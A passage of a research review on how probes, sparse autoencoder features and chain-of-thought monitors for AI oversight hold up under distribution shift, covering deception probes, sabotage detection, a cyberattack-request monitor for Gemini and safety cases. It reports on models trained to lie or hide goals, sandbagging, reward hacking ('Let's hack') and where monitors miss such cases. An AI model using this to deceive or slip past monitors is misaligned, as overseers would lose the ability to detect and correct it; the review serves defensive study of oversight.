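A dense probe fitted to the autoencoder's approximation x̂ instead of to x could use every feature, but it too did significantly worse than the ordinary dense probe after the shift. Limiting a probe to a few features is therefore only part of the problem, because the autoencoder had already lost some of the relevant information.

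The comparison may slightly favour dense probes. While inspecting the sparse features, the researchers noticed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets. Before running the tests, they removed these differences, which the dense probe might otherwise have learned.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results. It used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them, to search for the single features that best track whether a question can be answered. On new SQuAD examples, the best features were about 80% accurate and the dense probe about 90%.

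They then tried four other kinds of question. Several features and the dense probe did well on equations, where a problem was unanswerable if it used a variable with no stated value. A few features matched the probe on another set of passages with questions. The top features did badly on yes-or-no questions. The last kind of question was about a named actor's age, which a model can give for Gerard Butler but not for an unknown "Tania Scott". A few features did quite well on these questions, while the dense probe did badly.

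Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but not on the other datasets. Heindrich and colleagues also found that the autoencoder at an earlier layer contained good features for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had picked different ones.

### Image features after a shift

The most favourable claim for sparse features comes from a study of image networks. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on the final-layer activations of three networks. They then trained linear classifiers to recognise 1,000 kinds of object from either the original activations or the sparse features, and tested the classifiers on four shifted datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

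| Network and input to the classifier | Ordinary test images | New photographs | Sketches | Deliberately hard photographs | Artworks and cartoons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, original | 83.2 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| DINOv2, sparse features | 83.8 | 75.5 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 66.3 |
| CLIP, original | 79.7 | 70.2 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| CLIP, sparse features | 81.9 | 72.5 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.8 |
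| ResNet, original | 80.1 | 68.6 | 28.8 | 5.0 | 27.3 |
| ResNet, sparse features | 78.3 | 66.4 | 25.4 | 2.6 | 23.2 |

Olson and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their description of the sparse features as better than the original activations for generalization. Sparse features improved accuracy in 5 of the 12 comparisons on shifted data, and average accuracy over the four shifted datasets fell for all three networks. For DINOv2 it fell from 67.6% to 66.7%, because a loss of almost 9 points on artworks outweighed gains on the other three datasets. CLIP gained about as much on new photographs as on ordinary test images, so the gap between the two barely changed.

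The researchers also note that they lacked the resources to extensively tune the classifiers on the original activations, and that doing so might have raised those scores.

### New combinations of familiar features

A shift can also combine familiar elements in a new way. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that dense probes and sparse autoencoders both fail on such compositional shifts, but that a different method can succeed.

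Their argument starts from superposition, the idea that a network packs more concepts into its activations than it has activations. Here is a small example. Three concepts have strengths z₁, z₂ and z₃ between 0 and 1, and at most two of them are active in any text. The network stores them in two activations:

y₁ = z₁ − z₃,  y₂ = z₂ − z₃.

Suppose concept 1 is a medical topic, concept 2 is a formal tone and concept 3 is the French language. The training texts are either medical and formal, or formal and French. A probe has to detect whether z₁ is above 0.5. The rule "y₁ is above 0.5" is right for every training text, because none of them is both medical and French.

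A medical text in French with z₁ = 0.8 and z₃ = 0.6 has a first activation of only 0.2, so the rule misses it. If the strengths of both concepts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rule misses three-quarters of the French texts in which z₁ is above 0.5.

The two activations, 0.2 and −0.6, still contain the information, however. Concepts 1 and 2 could produce them only if z₂ = −0.6, and concepts 2 and 3 only if z₃ = −0.2. Strengths can't be negative, so the only explanation with two active concepts is the correct one, z₁ = 0.8 and z₃ = 0.6.

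Sparse coding performs this kind of search separately for each input. A sparse autoencoder uses a fixed encoder learned from training texts, which can be fitted to the combinations common in those texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite theory showing that, with a million concepts and 100 active at once, a search like this needs about 920 activations, while a linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical language model has about 4,000 per layer.

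One study compared sparse coding, sparse autoencoders and a dense probe on artificial data with up to 10,000 concepts, withholding some combinations of concepts from training. Sparse coding with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on the new combinations at every size. But nobody knows the true dictionary of a real network. When the dictionary was learned from the data, sparse coding beat the dense probe by 92% to 83% with up to about 500 concepts, but fell behind it as the number grew. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the dense probe at any size.

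To find which part was at fault, the researchers kept the autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with sparse coding. This didn't meaningfully improve recovery of the concepts, because many of the dictionary's directions were substantially wrong and a better search can't correct them. In the example, this would be like solving for the strengths with the wrong pair of equations.

In tests without distribution shift on eight text datasets, using activations from Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding with a learned dictionary averaged 95.8%, a dense probe 95.6% and an autoencoder 94.6%. No public benchmark yet withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so all the evidence on compositional shift comes from artificial data.

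### Why the results differ

The image classifiers could use every autoencoder feature, and there were eight times as many features as original activations. The sparse probes on language models used between 1 and 128 features. The image results therefore provide little evidence about whether a short list of named features is more robust. Sparse coding's good results depended on having the right dictionary, which people would supply in a bottleneck model by choosing and labelling the concepts.

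How often sparse probes win also depends on the strength of the baseline. Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for sparse probes that combine a feature's values across all the words of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined values this way, sparse probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. The share fell to 8.7% when they added a dense probe that also uses the whole text.

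Some of the negative results may understate how well sparse probes work. A commenter on the forum post *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* objects to using one layer for every task. A network might represent a property with a few features at one layer but not at another, so a poorly chosen layer would hurt a sparse probe more than a dense one. Heindrich and colleagues' results also differed considerably between layers. Still, a developer would have to find the right layer without data from the new setting.

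The interpretability researcher Samuel Marks objects that these experiments test whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, and he didn't expect even a perfect autoencoder to help much. He thinks a fairer test of interpretability would let a person read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use.

### Deleting features by name

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had already run such a test in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the labels gave no way to separate profession from gender.

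Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature matters to the classifier. If m(x) measures the classifier's error on a biography x, the effect of a feature is m(x with the feature set to zero) − m(x). The researchers approximated this with gradients, which is much faster than testing every feature separately. They kept the 67 features with large effects.
2. Have a person inspect each feature, using texts that activate it and the words it makes more or less likely. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the profession, including features that promote female-associated words in women's biographies.
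3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies with those features still deleted.

The researchers tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table gives accuracy in percent. The middle column shows how often the output matched the person's gender, so 50 is ideal.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
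|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Deleting 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Deleting 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Choosing the features by human judgment worked at least as well here as choosing them with balanced data, which a developer in this position wouldn't have. The researchers couldn't apply SHIFT to individual neurons because almost none had a recognisable meaning. Retraining helped more reliably than in the image bottlenecks, where models sometimes replaced deleted background concepts with new ones.

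But gender is unusually easy to detect in a biography, because words such as "she" and "his" reveal it. According to the forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, deleting gender-related words before training raised accuracy on the balanced set to 92.7%, compared with 89% for a probe trained on the original unbiased data. These figures come from a different language model, so they aren't directly comparable with the table. The autoencoder features may therefore have done little more than identify gender-related words.

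Word deletion requires someone to suspect gender in advance, while a person reviewing features can discover the problem during the review. Marks says the simple baseline makes him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder tasks. He still sees a use for it where developers can't collect data that separate the intended signal from the unwanted one. For example, human ratings might reward a model equally for giving the answer it represents as true and for giving the answer it predicts a human would believe. In the same discussion, another researcher doubted that this would happen often, since developers could put the effort into creating better data instead.

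Later work has made the procedure easier to measure and cheaper to run. *SAEBench* (2025) turned it into an automatic test of autoencoders, with the score

(accuracy after deletion − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training data − original accuracy).

By this formula, SHIFT without retraining achieved (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 86% of the possible gain. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used autoencoders specialised for the subject matter and raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining. But it used the balanced data to choose which features to delete, so the result is evidence for better features rather than for human judgment. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) kept the manual review of gender-related features but found them with a method that needed fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT.

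Developers can also remove unwanted concepts while a language model is still learning. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) identify directions in the activations that represent these concepts, then remove the activations' component along each direction during fine-tuning. For a direction v of length 1, this replaces an activation vector x with x − (x·v)v. Training must then reduce the model's errors using other directions, so the model has less opportunity to become dependent on the unwanted concepts.

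The features a person reviews are not always a stable part of the network, though all these methods assume they are. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders several times on the same activations, changing only the random starting point. They ranked features by how much deleting each one harmed the language model. In five of the ten models they studied, 43 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

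In the affected models, almost all the variation in the activations lies along a single direction, and each training run builds that direction from a different set of features. Even a careful reviewer could name and delete a feature that exists only because of the random starting point. The original SHIFT experiment was probably less exposed to this problem because its autoencoders were trained with a penalty on the total strength of the features, as in the basic formula. In Delisle and Tan's tests, 95% to 100% of the top features recurred across runs with that kind of training. For newer types of autoencoder, they propose removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. With this change, between 73% and 99.5% of the top features recurred, a higher share than without it.

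## Keeping oversight signals valid when conditions change

When researchers deleted gender-related features from the biography classifier, they could check the result against labelled biographies, but people who use a probe to monitor a language model in deployment rarely have labels. If a model starts to misgrade knees, radiologists will probably notice eventually. But if a deception probe stops tracking deception, it still produces a score for every reply, and nobody knows which replies were deceptive. Staff who investigate alerts learn about false alarms, but they don't usually look at the cases the monitor let through.

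### What a shift does to an alarm

Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 95% of bad cases but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 cases, it catches 95 of the 100 bad ones and raises 999 false alarms, so about 1 alert in 12 is real. If a shift raises the false alarm rate to 5%, the monitor raises 4,995 false alarms and about 1 alert in 54 is real.

In general, if p is the share of cases that are bad, t the share of bad cases caught and f the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

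pt / [pt + (1 − p)f].

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) applies this formula to human auditors. At a 50% confidence threshold, they flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 harmless ones. If 1% of assignments were sabotaged, 1.6% of their flags would be correct.

This kind of failure may not show up in AUC at all. AUC depends only on how the scores rank the cases, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. But that shift changes the share of cases that score above a fixed alarm threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless and bad cases are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 3.97. A threshold of 2.33 then reproduces the original monitor's detection and false alarm rates.

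| Change to every score | AUC | False alarm rate | Bad cases caught | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 1% | 95% | 9% |
| Up by 0.68 | 0.998 | 5% | 99% | 2% |
| Down by 0.68 | 0.998 | 0.13% | 83% | 39% |

When scores fall, the monitor misses 17 of every 100 bad cases instead of 5. Staff who read the alerts would think it had improved, because a much larger share of the alerts are real. To discover the extra misses from a random sample of unflagged cases, they would have to read about 6,000 cases for each missed one they found.

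Even if scores don't change, a high AUC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe that detected falsification by AI agents with an AUC of 0.979. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the agents' deceptive runs. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

### Probes for deception

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed in 2025. Goldowsky-Dill's team instructed a language model to be honest or to be deceptive, then supplied the same reply in both cases, such as the start of "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They left out the end of the reply so that the probe couldn't learn from whether the statement turned out to be true. They then trained a logistic regression to predict from the model's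 activations which instruction it had received.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that a probe trained on simple facts worked on Llama-3.3-70B in quite different scenarios, including one in which the model conceals insider trading. The probe's AUCs were 0.96 to 0.999.

The lie detector's alarm threshold was less reliable. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of each reply's average score. When they corrected this, the share of lies caught in role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The problem didn't show up in the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

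The same recipe also gives different results on different models. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used it on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Three of their five probes had an AUC of 1.000 on new examples similar to the training data. The best probe reached 0.992 on a dataset where, as in training, the honest and deceptive replies were identical and only the instructions differed. On role-playing scenarios, where the replies differed too, the best AUC was 0.706, compared with 0.964 for the original probe on the larger model. Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most plausible reason for the lower score. A developer who switches models therefore can't assume a retrained probe will work as well.

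#### Different kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten deception datasets using Gemma 2 9B. With the original instructions, the average AUC was 0.689. On questions from the MASK benchmark, which pressures a model to lie about facts it knows, the AUC was 0.374, worse than guessing.

They then wrote new pairs of instructions, many aimed at a particular type of deception, such as concealment or evasion. The single probe that did best on a validation set raised the average AUC to 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797 and the AUC on the MASK questions to 0.697. These last two figures are upper limits, because the researchers used the test labels to choose the probes. They also made artificial datasets for 16 types of deception, where the right probe was known in advance. The matching probe beat the original in 12 of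 16, but it was among the best three in only 8.

The activations usually contained the necessary information. Probes trained on examples from the test dataset itself had AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation between probes, while the choice of training facts explained 2.5%.

In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about known software problems, but the original probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest the probe may react when the model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists other things that deception probes have learned to detect and mislabel as deception, including negation, writing style, how probable the text is, and scenarios that merely involve deception.

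Pooled results can hide such failures. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the detectors had overall AUCs of 0.94 and 0.98 on two Llama models. They separated lies told on instruction from truthful replies almost perfectly, but barely distinguished spontaneous lies from the truth.

#### What a score below chance means

Jayabahu shows that a probe's training labels can produce an AUC below 0.5, a result that might otherwise suggest the model has learned to hide the truth from the probe. In his game, a model should tell an ally a secret bit (0 or 1) and tell a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so training a probe only on those conversations doesn't determine which of the two it learns to detect.

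With rivals, the truth and the prescribed answer are always opposite, so a probe that follows the prescribed answer has an AUC for the truth close to 0. For a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to deceive rivals, the AUC was 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the truth. However, this probe had about twice as much training data, and the prompt stated the true bit outright, which made it easier to recover. A monitor trained only on cooperative behaviour can therefore have a label that is ambiguous in the situations the monitor is meant for.

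#### Choosing which directions to use

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, treat the problem as choosing the right part of the activations. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B. When tested on other datasets, probes that used all the activations had AUCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

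They then found the top 100 principal components of the training activations, which are the directions along which the activations varied most. A search that used labelled test examples picked 8 to 15 of these components on average. A probe restricted to them, with its weights still fitted to the role-playing data, reached 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset and 0.832 on sandbagging. So some directions did transfer well, but ranking components by how heavily the original probe used them didn't identify those directions.

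To choose components without test data, Yoo and Skapars had a language model look at the examples at each end of a component, describe the contrast, and rate how well it should generalize. The 19 components that got the highest rating both times gave AUCs of 0.881 and 0.662 on the same two datasets, recovering 78% and 25% of the improvement from the search.

Descriptions in words helped here, as they did when people reviewed sparse autoencoder features, even though nobody had defined the directions beforehand. But this study used one model and one training dataset, and it didn't test whether the components affect the model's behaviour.

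#### Lies that a model learned in training

Cooney and colleagues compared lies that models told on instruction with lies they had learned through fine-tuning. They made 13 models that deny their hidden beliefs or behaviours when asked. One kind, for example, treats the user as female when translating into French but says it doesn't know the user's gender. The table gives the median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

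| Detector | Accuracy, instructed lies | Accuracy, trained lies | AUC, instructed lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of the original type | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. This comparison favours it, because the researchers had used the written reasoning to confirm that the models held the hidden beliefs.

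More varied training data seems to help a lot. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources. Most of the false statements in these transcripts contradict something earlier in the conversation. Some of the probes combine information from many layers and tokens. In SHADE-Arena, where an agent pursues a hidden side task while doing ordinary work, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, and the best monitor that read the agent's actions had 0.977. Performance was still rising at the largest amount of training data.

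They also tested eight models that deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. AUCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight and 0.63 for the worst. The weak results on trained lies therefore did not reflect a general limit of probes. As with the robot policies that worked from pixels, variety in training provided robustness that a simpler system lacked.

These results provide less evidence about alarm thresholds. The researchers set each threshold for the sabotage tests using the test episodes, so it is unclear whether a threshold chosen beforehand would work as well. They also note that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments.

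### Probes in a deployed product

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a Google DeepMind monitor meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, but users can give Gemini prompts of up to about a million tokens, such as whole code repositories. The table shows error rates for several designs.

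| Monitor | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Attacks missed, several-turn conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe (learned weighted average) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
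| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Probe using the highest average over a short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

The linear probe missed almost every attack in long prompts but raised few false alarms there, so staff who saw only the alerts would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

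Averaging token scores over a long prompt dilutes a short harmful request. If a 100-token request scores 10 points per token above the surrounding text, it raises the average of a 900,000-token prompt by only about 0.001 points. Taking the maximum score instead avoids this dilution, but a long prompt has many more chances to cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores high enough by chance to cause a false alarm, about 59% of harmless prompts of that length will cause at least one.

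The selected design averages over windows of ten tokens and then takes the highest average. It handled long prompts without being trained on them, whereas adding long prompts to the training data made training 22 times as expensive. But it still missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. No design did best on every kind of shift, and all of them still had trouble with prompts written to get past safeguards. Google DeepMind used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

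### Written reasoning as an intermediate variable

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act, and a person or another model can read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why this monitoring can work.

One is that models need written reasoning for hard tasks. In a transformer, the design behind almost all leading language models, information passes through a fixed number of layers at each token. A result from a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes it down and reads it back. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, as an answer in a bottleneck model must pass through its concepts. Models learn from human writing and tend to use language much as people do, though they could in principle use words in ways people can't follow.

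Models also often write down their reasoning even when they could do without it. For example, they have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. This tendency gives weaker assurance because the architecture doesn't require it. Harmful actions that need little reasoning may leave no trace in the text.

Korbak and colleagues warn that heavier training that rewards only final answers might make a model's written reasoning less readable, and that training that grades the reasoning directly might make it a less faithful record. New architectures could also reason at length in activations instead of text. A monitor that worked on one model may therefore fail on its successor, even if users ask the same questions.

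#### How monitorability varies

Researchers call a model's reasoning monitorable to the extent that a reader can use it to predict properties of the model's behaviour. In one test, they change something in the input, see whether the model's behaviour changes, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the input change influenced the behaviour.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) measured how training affects monitorability in a small reasoning model. Allowing longer responses during training reduced it in most subject areas, and training on hard problems improved it much less than training on easy or medium ones. Monitorability was also lower when the test problems were harder. The paper's explanation is that when a model can't reliably work out an answer, it may use a hint in the prompt without saying so.

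This only seems to conflict with the argument that hard tasks force models to reason in writing. That argument applies to tasks that a model solves by reasoning, and a model that copies a hint has avoided the reasoning. A task's difficulty alone is therefore a poor guide to whether the text is informative.

Changing a model's architecture can have little effect on how easily it is monitored. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) studied a model that produces whole blocks of text at a time and found it about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model. This may be because the block-based model still wrote its reasoning across many blocks in sequence. The paper also cites a finding by Guan and colleagues that longer chains of thought are generally more monitorable. That finding concerns how much a model writes when it answers, while the result for the small reasoning model concerns the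 length allowed during training.

Developers can also train for monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a method that substantially restored monitorability in models where compression of the reasoning or pressure from a monitor had reduced it. In models that had not lost monitorability, the method improved predictions of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks, both by monitors that read the text and by probes.

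For routine tracking, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes asking a language model to score a model's written reasoning for legibility (whether people can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer). A fall in these scores after a training run is a useful warning, but high scores don't show that the model used the reasoning it wrote.

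#### A stated judgment and the model's conduct

What a model says when asked separately about an action is weaker evidence of how it will behave than the reasoning that precedes the action. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a study of an incident in which a model had carried out an attack during a test. When asked separately, the model often judged that such an attack would be harmful, so an overseer who relied on those answers would have expected it to refrain.

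The model may have answered the question accurately, but it did so in a different conversation, and nothing required its actions to depend on that judgment. A label such as "the model considers this harmful" can therefore be true without helping an overseer predict what the model will do.

### Checking and repairing a signal

Labelled data from the new conditions is the best test of whether a signal still works. Bajwa and Poesio conclude that evaluation data should differ from the training data as much as the deployment setting does. For Gemini, tests on long prompts revealed a failure that tests on short ones would have missed.

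Harmless cases are fairly easy to collect, but developers need many of them. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 harmless cases with no false alarms. In the sabotage study, auditors never reached 90% confidence of sabotage on any of the 49 harmless assignments. That result would still occur one time in twenty if the actual false alarm rate were almost 6%.

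Bad cases are much harder to collect. If they are 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 100,000 contains only about 100, so developers usually have to construct them. The constructed cases can be mislabeled, and a good detector could then score badly on them. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. In another dataset, of supposed lies by Llama-3.3-70B, an automated check disagreed with 34% of the labels.

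#### Noticing a shift without labels

An operator can at least compare new inputs with those used to validate the signal. Some differences, such as prompt length or language, are easy to measure.

The share of cases that trigger an alert is also informative. In the worked example, 10,000 cases produce about 109 alerts at first, 509 after scores rise and 22 after they fall. Either change would stand out. But suppose harmless cases keep their scores while bad cases score lower, so that the monitor catches only half of the bad cases. The number of alerts then drops from 109 to 105, which is well within ordinary variation. The rarer the bad cases are, the less the alert rate shows about whether the monitor still catches them.

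A concept encoder's uncertainty has a similar limit, since it rises on noisy images but may stay low when the encoder infers a concept from the species. Unusual readings are a good reason to collect new labels, but their absence is only weak evidence that a signal still works.

#### Recalibrating

If every score has risen by 0.68, raising the threshold by 0.68 restores the original monitor exactly. The operator can estimate the new threshold without labels. Nearly all cases are harmless, so a threshold that about 1% of current cases exceed will give a false alarm rate of about 1%.

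*Gate AI* (2026), which evaluates a security filter for language models, measures whether one threshold suits several sources of data. For each source, it finds the threshold that would produce the target false alarm rate, then calculates how widely these thresholds spread around the common one. A wide spread means the common threshold is wrong for some sources.

Moving the threshold doesn't help if the ranking has deteriorated. On the trained lies, the original type of probe had an AUC of 0.75. If its scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate would catch only about 9% of the lies.

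Retraining the probe can improve the ranking, but it can also change what the probe measures. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts and compared a probe retrained for each prompt with one that stayed fixed. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on held-out conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals the retrained probe's AUC was 0.080 and the fixed one's was 0.986. Retraining only on cooperative behaviour had produced a probe whose ranking was almost reversed on conversations with rivals, and validation on more cooperative data didn't reveal the problem.

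#### Combining signals

Two monitors help most when they fail on different cases. Suppose each misses 5% of bad cases and has a 1% false alarm rate, and their errors are independent. An operator who investigates whenever either one raises an alarm will miss 0.25% of bad cases, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. If both monitors miss the same cases, the operator will still miss 5%, and the second monitor will only add false alarms.

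Kramár and colleagues combined signals in a way that takes less compute. Their probe classified the clear cases, and the uncertain ones went to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of cases sent on, the combination had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide. This method depends on the probe being uncertain when it is wrong. If a linear probe confidently classified attacks in long prompts as harmless, those attacks would never reach the second monitor.

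Probes complement monitors that read written reasoning, because a probe doesn't need the reasoning to be legible. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes reasoning monitors as one of several layers of defence, alongside safety training, behavioural testing and code review. The layers add less protection if they miss the same cases, and testing each one separately can't show this. Developers need to test them on the same cases from the shifted distribution and count how many every layer misses.

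#### Safety cases built on a bottleneck

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A signal must meet a higher standard to support a safety case than to be useful in an audit. Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could plausibly serve as one auditing tool among many. They think current methods are far from supporting high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, such as a claim that there is at least a 95% chance that the model does not believe it has a certain goal.

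*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out what a safety case based on a model's written reasoning would need. Developers would have to keep the reasoning monitorable or translate it into text that people can monitor. They would also have to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down.

A concept bottleneck might provide another basis for safety cases. The forum post *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes an assistant that answers questions about a language model's behaviour. An encoder reduces the model's activations to a short list of active concepts, and a decoder has to answer from that list alone. A commenter calls safety cases built on concept bottlenecks "very promising", for much the same reasons as safety cases built on written reasoning, but gives no experimental evidence.

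The bottleneck ensures that the assistant's answers depend on the listed concepts, but those concepts may leave out some of what drives the language model's behaviour, since that model acts on its full activations. The concepts also need to keep their meaning in new conditions, and the bird and robot experiments showed that they may not. A later comment in the same discussion suggests testing these systems with out-of-distribution prompts. For a safety case, those tests would have to check the concept readings as well as the assistant's answers.
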